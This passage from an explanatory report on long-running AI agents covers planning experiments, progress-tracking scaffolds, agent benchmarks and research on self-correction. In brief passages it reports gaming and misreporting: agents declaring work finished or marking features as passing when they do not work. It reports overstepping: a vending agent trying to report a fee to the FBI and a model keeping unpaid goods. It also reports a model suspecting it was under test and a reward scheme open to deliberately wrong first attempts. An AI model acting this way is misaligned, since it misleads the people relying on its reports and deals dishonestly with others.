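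Output limits do not fully explain the models' failures. Lawsen estimated that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to write out a Towers of Hanoi solution for 12 or 13 disks, but conceded that most models failed well before that point. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Towers of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported that, with eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, so they had not simply declined to write out the end.

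The failures on the smaller puzzles are therefore real, but they are weak evidence about the models' ability to plan. The programs show that the models could already produce the method for Towers of Hanoi, which would also explain why giving them the method did not help. Sinha and colleagues interpret the results the same way, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before making a mistake.

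River Crossing fits this reading less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, typically producing only about four valid moves. Such an early mistake suggests trouble finding the right moves more than trouble carrying them out. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. They did not report a test with the algorithm supplied for River Crossing, so their experiment cannot show whether the model failed at planning or at carrying out the plan.

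Another objection is that the failures don't matter, because an agent with access to a computer would write the program and run it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, and that a model that cannot follow steps reliably may not use tools reliably either. In practice, the results matter most for work that no short program can do. Our migration agent, for example, can use a script to count its routines, but it still has to translate most of them one by one.

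### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tackled Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves, using a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. The context therefore never grew, and no call included a history of earlier answers that could lead to self-conditioning.

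For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model was often confused when it produced them. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

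The model, gpt-4.1-mini, made roughly one error in a thousand short answers. At that rate, calling it once per move would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. In the actual run, every move was correct.

A lead of three needs at least three answers per move, so the run took more than three million calls. In general, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the number of calls for s moves at

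s × k / (v(2p − 1))

where v is the share of answers that the system does not discard. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At this error rate, a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of four. Giving each call several moves would be much more expensive, because whole sequences of moves would then have to match before they counted as votes for the same answer. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, because it offered the lowest expected cost among the commercial models they compared, saving thousands of dollars.

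The researchers divided the task into single moves themselves and gave every call a two-line rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Models often suggest this strategy when asked, but the system did not have to find it. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan". In a small follow-up, models also divided the work themselves, voting on how to break multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers into parts. With enough votes, they solved all of the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

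Voting worked because the model rarely made the same mistake twice. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, one move needed 18 votes, and in sample answers for the two wrong candidates, the model had misread the same peg.

### Newer models and hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the method fails on a puzzle where mistakes repeat. They supplied the strategy for Checker Jumping and tested four models, including GPT-5.2, with a separate call for each move. Most moves almost never went wrong, but on larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting usually selects the wrong answer on those moves, however many votes the system collects. A later call can't correct the error either, because it receives only the current position, with no sign that anything went wrong.

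Different models had trouble with mostly different moves, unlike the two models in Iyengar's mathematics data. Combining models might therefore help here, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

Their solution was to let the model look ahead when several answers for a move disagreed. The system asked the model to work out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and then took a vote on the disputed move. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it worked out each move separately. So the models could correct some of their mistakes without external feedback once they had enough context to see the consequences. However, the system still accepts a mistake that every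 answer shares, because it looks ahead only when answers disagree.

Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, whereas GPT-5.2 usually got all eight moves right if the first was right. Pushkin and Abbé see this as a helpful form of self-conditioning. Their evidence is weaker than that from the altered histories, because a correct first move may also indicate that the model started from an easy position.

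### When the model has to make the plan

PlanBench, a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tests planning directly. The model receives a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the "mystery" versions, unrelated words replace the names of the actions, so the model can't rely on having read about familiar problems such as stacking blocks.

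Early language models did very badly on such tests. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models cannot plan or check plans by themselves but can be a useful source of ideas. In their proposed system, LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan and outside checkers test it. If the plan fails, the model tries again with the checkers' criticisms in its prompt. The system outputs only plans that pass, so they are as reliable as the checkers and the description of the world that the checkers use.

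Recent models do much better, and some no longer seem to need outside help on this benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models inside a pipeline built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. On four PlanBench tasks, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way, while the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini from 77% to 92%. Newer models do not always need less help, since GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in the pipeline, where it scored 100% on three tasks and more than 90% on the fourth.

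PlanBench has also become too easy to measure the best models. Its Blocks World problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated, harder problems of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools or feedback, and a program called VAL checked their finished plans. For comparison, three conventional planning programs had 30 minutes per problem.

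| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Random names lowered the scores of every model that could solve any of the problems, so familiar words do help. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a well-known puzzle behind the random names, and memory may have helped it in those cases. In four of the eight types of problem it never recognised the puzzle, yet it still solved only seven fewer of those problems than with the original names. On Rovers, a set of problems about coordinating exploration vehicles, it solved only 16 of 45, compared with 34 for LAMA. The test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners remain much better at finding the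 shortest one. They also usually need only seconds on a single processor.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for problems of this kind. Most of the reasons for using outside checkers remain. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL a user would have no guarantee that the other 245 plans were valid. A conventional planner, by contrast, is designed to return only valid plans. The experiment is still encouraging about self-correction. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and nothing outside the model corrected them before it submitted them, so the model either made very few mistakes or repaired them in its reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues examined that reasoning for strategies and signs of memorisation but did not count errors and repairs.

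### What a supplied plan hides

In the running-sum task, the next word is correct whatever the model has done so far, so a mistake never requires a new plan. If the migration agent discovers halfway through that many routines depend on an Oracle feature that PostgreSQL lacks, however, it may have to reorder the remaining work and redo some of what it has finished.

Whoever supplies the plan also decides how large the steps are and what information each one needs. In Towers of Hanoi, the previous move and the position of the disks are enough to determine the next move, and only one answer is right. But two correct translations of the discount routine may look different, so a vote that counts only exact matches could fail to choose either. A vote that allowed for differences would need a way to judge whether two programs do the same thing.

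Planning benchmarks leave more to the model, but they still specify every action's conditions and effects. A PDDL description of the migration agent's task would have had to include, in advance, how PostgreSQL handles a missing row.

An agent can carry out a bad plan perfectly. To notice that something is missing from the plan, it has to compare its work with the original goal.

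## Tests of whether agents keep track of their progress

To compare its work with the original goal, an agent has to know what it has finished, what it has tried without success and what remains. Keeping track of this was easy in the running-sum and Towers of Hanoi experiments, but in most long jobs the information is spread across hundreds of earlier steps, too many to fit in the context window.

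Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent working across sessions to a software project where engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Suppose our migration agent begins a new session after translating 180 of its 300 routines. The translated files show roughly what it has finished, but not that an earlier session wasted two hours on a conversion tool that didn't work, so the new session may well try it again. If nobody kept the list of all 300 routines, the agent could also mistake the 180 files for the complete job.

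### Ways of carrying progress forward

The simplest remedy is a written task list, which the agent makes at the start and ticks off as it goes. Version control adds a history of the work. With Git, the most widely used version-control program, the agent saves a labelled version of the code after each piece of work. In a later session, the agent can then see what changed and go back to a version that worked.

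When the context window fills up, compaction replaces older steps with a summary so the same agent can continue, while trimming deletes selected items such as old tool results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that these decisions are irreversible and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic employees, warned in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that summaries can also drift. For example, a note that a discount routine "works for customers with a discount" might become "discount routine works" the second time the scaffold summarises it.

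A more drastic approach, which Anthropic used with Sonnet 4.5, is to clear the context and pass notes to a fresh agent. This removes earlier mistakes and the risk of self-conditioning on them, but the new agent has only the information in the notes.

Agents can also keep separate memory files. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a description of the project and a dated work log of what the agent tried, which bugs it found and whether each fix worked. Such a log would have kept our migration agent from trying the conversion tool twice. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that stores every event outside the context window, where the agent can look up any of them, such as the steps leading up to a particular action. After a crash, the work can resume from the last event. However, the agent still has to realise that it has forgotten something before it will look it up.

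Finally, the scaffold can save checkpoints, which spare the agent a great deal of repeated work if its checks are reliable.

### Anthropic's scaffold for long programming jobs

In 2025, Anthropic described running Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop, with compaction, over many context windows, on requests such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic website working again. Later in a project, a new session would see that a lot was finished and declare the job done.

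The solution was to give the first session a different prompt, which told the agent to prepare the project for the sessions that followed. Each of those worked on one feature at a time. The account lists four failures with a fix for each:

| Failure | Preparation in the first session | Routine in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the whole project finished too early | Write a list of all required features | Read the list and choose one unfinished feature |
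| Leaving behind bugs or undocumented work | Set up Git and a progress file | Read both and test the app before starting; save the code and update the file at the end |
| Marking a feature as done too early | Write the same list of features | Mark a feature as passing only after careful testing |
| Wasting time working out how to run the app | Write a script that starts it | Read the script first |

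For the claude.ai copy, the list contained more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, all initially marked as failing. The engineers prompted later sessions to change only that mark and never to delete or rewrite a test. They stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

The accuracy of a task list depends on how well the agent checks its work. Claude often ran some tests on its code and then marked a feature as done without noticing that it did not work in the finished app. It did much better when the engineers gave it a browser and told it to test the app as a user would. But it could not see certain pop-up windows through the browser tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

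The account gives no success rates and covers only web apps, so it cannot show how much each fix contributed. A detailed feature list can also cause harm. Wilson noted that the first session sometimes wrote mistaken design decisions into the list's hundreds of features, and later sessions had to implement them.

Newer models still declare work finished too early. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The testing agent then found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users could not drag clips along the timeline. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a developer's two weeks with the same problem. The agent announces that it has finished, Meiklejohn finds a part that does not work, the agent fixes it, and the cycle repeats. This is one person's account,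 but it fits what Anthropic's engineers saw.

### Vending-Bench: running a small business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep track of their progress on a job whose individual steps are easy. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It orders goods by email and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person at the machine, to stock the shelves and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model's context includes only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it can store information in a scratchpad and two databases.

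Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. The trouble usually began on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, when the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. Often they were due later that day, so the second agent reported that it had nothing to stock.

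Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In another, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text and failed to use a tool for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro believed that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its money. Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old delivery email and went back to selling.

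Backlund and Petersson also tested whether these failures happened because the context had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token context filled. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length alone could not explain the decline.

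That correlation is sensitive to the inclusion of Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even the higher figure would not show that a full context causes failure, because a model that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its context and to get into trouble. The comparison also does not test whether forgetting causes failure. The scaffold drops the oldest messages once the context is full, so a failure weeks later could still come from lost information.

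The individual runs are better evidence. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived can find out by checking its inventory, so it does not need a longer memory to avoid the mistake. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back, so the summaries did not serve as a memory, though writing them may have helped it think.

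Current models do much better on a harder version. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Agents again start with $500, and their score is their final bank balance. In September 2026, the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* showed GPT-6 Astra first with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. These scores are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure cited in Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*.

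These balances also depend on how well a model bargains and how honest it is, so a model can get a low score even if it keeps accurate track of its stock. Andon Labs found, for example, that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model suspected throughout that it was taking a test, bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

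### EdgeBench: improvement over twelve hours

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep a business going, whereas ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much an agent improves a piece of work over a long run. It contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Agents get at least 12 hours per task, and human experts take 57.2 hours on average. An agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a judge, which runs hidden tests and returns scores or comments.

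| Model | Score after 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but they earned at least two thirds of their final score in the first two hours. Averaged over all tasks, the score after t hours closely follows the curve

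S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half that level, and β controls how steeply it rises. The curve describes the average well, but single tasks often show long plateaus and sudden jumps. The curve also uses the best result so far, which can never fall, so an agent that damaged its work in the tenth hour would keep its score from the ninth.

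An agent could get a rising curve just by making many attempts and getting lucky with one. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous run averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six, so the agent was building on its earlier work. It kept its files, the judge's feedback and its context, so the result does not show which of these mattered most.

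Another comparison varied only the size of the context window. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000 tokens after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Notes and files did not fully make up for the smaller window. But the gap narrowed slightly over time, when it should have widened if the agent with less context had been steadily losing track of its work.

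In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted its work 224 times, and only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately. Once the agent saw that its curves for the speed and separation of the two black holes were the main weakness, it concentrated on them, and 17 submissions in about an hour raised the score for that part from 64.2 to 89.0. In the final hours it kept the core that already worked and fixed the remaining problems. Its overall score rose from 42.8 at the start to 67.0. The agent made good use of its record of failed attempts, but the judge's scores had shown it which part to work on.

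### AgentRewind: going back to an earlier state

In the EdgeBench run, the agent could usually keep a good version and build on it, but some mistakes destroy things that an agent needs later. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent undo such mistakes. Before each of the model's decisions, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its workspace. An agent that believes it is stuck can ask to rewind. It chooses a checkpoint from a list and writes a note on what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the context together, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue.

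The same researchers created MettleBench to test the system. Each of its 82 engineering tasks has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When an agent submits its work, a program reports only the first unmet requirement. The run ends in failure if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images, build a catalogue and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When it continued from there, it could not recreate the originals. When it started over with notes from earlier attempts, it recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point before it built the catalogue, kept the repairs,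 chose the right setting and completed the task.

Across the whole benchmark, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but files stay as they are | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but context stays as it is | 65.9% |
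| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Two of the three incomplete versions did worse than no rewinding. If the system restores the context but not the files, the agent's record of its work no longer matches the workspace. If it restores both without a note, the agent has no memory of the failed attempt and can easily repeat it.

The researchers also restarted 50 failed runs from their final states, with a prompt to try something different. The agents completed 15 with AgentRewind and 4 without it.

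MettleBench suits this kind of system especially well because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, such as permanently deleting old versions of code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks out of 89. AgentRewind also restores nothing outside the workspace. If our migration agent's PostgreSQL server runs elsewhere, rewinding would restore the old code but not the database, and the two would no longer match.

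### How much belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

MettleBench allows a rough comparison of the effects of the model and the scaffold. With the same scaffold, replacing GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the success rate by 28.5 points. Adding AgentRewind to GPT-5.4 raised it by 25.6 points, and rewinding added 23.2 and 15.8 points on two other scaffolds. These figures do not separate the model's contribution to the final score from the scaffold's, because each depends on the other. The scaffold makes rewinding possible, but the model determines when to rewind, how far to go back and what to write in the note.

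Rankings of models often hide the effect of the setup. Vending-Bench gave every model the same simple loop, so the differences between them came from the models, although a better scaffold might have helped some more than others. EdgeBench ran the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 4.8 also had a context window of up to a million tokens in most of its runs, while GPT-5.5 had 256,000. After twelve hours, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points, less than the 4.4 points it gained from a larger window on the 42-task subset. Their ranking could therefore reflect the setup as much as the models.

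Changing the scaffold can make a much larger difference. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on this benchmark with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Chen and colleagues observe that the scaffold is often what limits how long a task an agent can complete.

The results also depend partly on outside checks. After each submission, MettleBench's program reports to the agent roughly what is still wrong. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such checks to recognise when a run has stalled.

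## Experiments on models correcting their own reasoning

When nothing outside an agent shows that it has made an error, it can only use intrinsic self-correction. By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers this way. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) retested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that models usually made their answers worse.

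### When a second look made answers worse

Huang and colleagues asked each model a question, had it review its answer for problems, and then had it answer again with the review in its context. Each model could go through this process twice. Their benchmarks included GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

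| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when right | Two rounds, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The middle column shows why some earlier results had looked so good. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the process once the model was right, so the model could correct wrong answers but had no chance to change right answers to wrong ones.

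Even random guessing does well under this rule. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a program that kept every right answer and made up to two random guesses among the untried options for each wrong one would fix half of the wrong answers on average. These guesses would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% without any reasoning.

When the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suggested that asking a model to review its answer adds no information about the problem and may lead it to abandon a good answer.

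*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports instead that self-correction works if the prompt does not hint that the answer is wrong and the model always chooses its most likely next token. But Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 with that token setting and several neutral prompts, and accuracy still fell. The size of the drop depended on the prompt. With the best one, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by half a percentage point on each benchmark, or one question out of 200.

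Some other successes came from unfair comparisons. In one method, several copies of a model debate their answers. Debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per problem, while choosing the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another study, models had to write text containing a given set of words. Self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt had left out instructions that appeared in the correction prompt. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

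### Finding an error and repairing it

A model that makes its answers worse when it revises them may be bad at finding errors, fixing them, or both. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. For most of the tasks, human annotators marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly.

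Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of solutions. PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, did so in at most 25%. Asking about each step separately often helped models find errors, but it also made them flag more error-free solutions.

To test repair, the researchers told the system where the first error was. The system deleted everything from that step on, then had PaLM 2 generate a different step and finish the solution. Depending on the task, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22%.

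Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding errors was the main bottleneck. Their results support that, but on every task most wrong answers stayed wrong even when PaLM 2 had the exact location of the error. PaLM 2 was also not shown the rejected step or told what was wrong with it, so the experiment tested retrying from the right place more than understanding a mistake.

Retrying also changed as many as 11% of right answers to wrong ones. The researchers calculated that on the task with swapped objects, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6% with this method, while one with 99% accuracy would drop to 92.8%. As in the false-alarm calculation, a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose.

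*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar conclusion. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they could not produce that feedback themselves. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone.

Self-correction worked when a tool supplied feedback, such as the result of running the model's code. It also worked after extensive fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples, often more than 100,000) and on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each person's birthplace separately.

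Kamoi and colleagues also warn against giving a model useful information only at the correction stage. If the model can search the web while revising but not while writing its first answer, an improvement may show only that searching helps.

### Errors that a model knows how to fix

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, or because it has that knowledge and does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue.

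When the model's answer to "1 + 1" began by giving 3, for example, the model simply stopped. When the user's message contained the same wrong answer, the model corrected it. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer / share corrected in the user's message)

Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot was 97% on grade-school mathematics, so it almost never fixed errors in its own answer that it could fix in the user's message.

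Tsui inserted these errors, so the figures don't show how often models miss mistakes they make naturally. In a further test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to fix those, but they missed the rest even when the errors seemed to come from someone else, so the blind spot may not be the main problem for most real mistakes.

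Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of the errors in its own answers without the added word and 87% with it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. But every item in Tsui's test contained an error, so the test could not show how many right answers a model would change to wrong ones if it always rechecked its work.

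Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models usually leave out false starts. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in several training sets. The typical example contained none of these words in ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of text from reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot on these tests by 76%. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of rechecking rather than more mathematics.

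### Training a model to revise its answers

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to correct its own reasoning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a mathematics problem, then asked it to correct any error without telling it whether there was one. Before training, the second attempt was much worse than the first. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections did not help much.

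| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

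The last two columns give percentages of all problems. A model fine-tuned only on successful corrections changed right answers too often, and one also fine-tuned on examples of right answers left unchanged made few changes. The fine-tuning examples also contained errors from an earlier version of the model, and learning to fix those did not teach the model to fix the errors it made after training.

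Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But if the reward depends only on whether the answers are right, a model can do equally well by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and models quickly learned to do that.

The researchers' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the untrained model. It therefore has to improve by revising. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

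α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

Suppose α is 2 and a right answer is worth 1. The second attempt then earns 3 if it fixes a wrong answer, 1 if it repeats a right answer, and −2 if it spoils a right answer. In principle, the model could gain by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. This does not seem to have happened, since first attempts became more accurate.

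Before training, the model's second attempts were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first attempts. After training, they were 4.4 points more accurate. Most of this improvement came from a 14.4-point drop in the share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. The share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. Even after training, the model corrected only about one in seven of its wrong answers.

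Results on programming were better. A different Gemini model trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second, without seeing any test results. It fixed about a third of its wrong programs.

SCoRe's accuracy also improved with extra computing power. Choosing the most common answer from 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then choosing the most common answer raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so their results do not show whether a model would keep improving over many rounds, as a long job might require.

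Training the model only to get its first attempt right raised its first-attempt accuracy in mathematics to 61.8%, slightly higher than SCoRe's, but it did not make the model good at revising, as its second attempts were 2.4 points less accurate than its first.

### Where "wait" came from

A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that self-correction could appear without anyone training for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from its base model using only reinforcement learning. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to answer questions.

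For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer.

The model also began checking its work and trying alternatives. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In the best-known example, it stopped partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. DeepSeek presented this as evidence that a model can develop advanced strategies with the right incentives.

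Other researchers doubted that the behaviour was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could sometimes recognise the mistake during pre-training. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found reflection in a small base model, though much less often than in a version fine-tuned on output from R1.

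By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking or backtracking early in reinforcement learning and steadily more later. These findings are compatible if the base model can already reflect but seldom does, and reinforcement learning makes it reflect more often.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated where models get the word "wait". They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models in which the word was almost absent. Median accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 42.9 percentage points, yet the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs.

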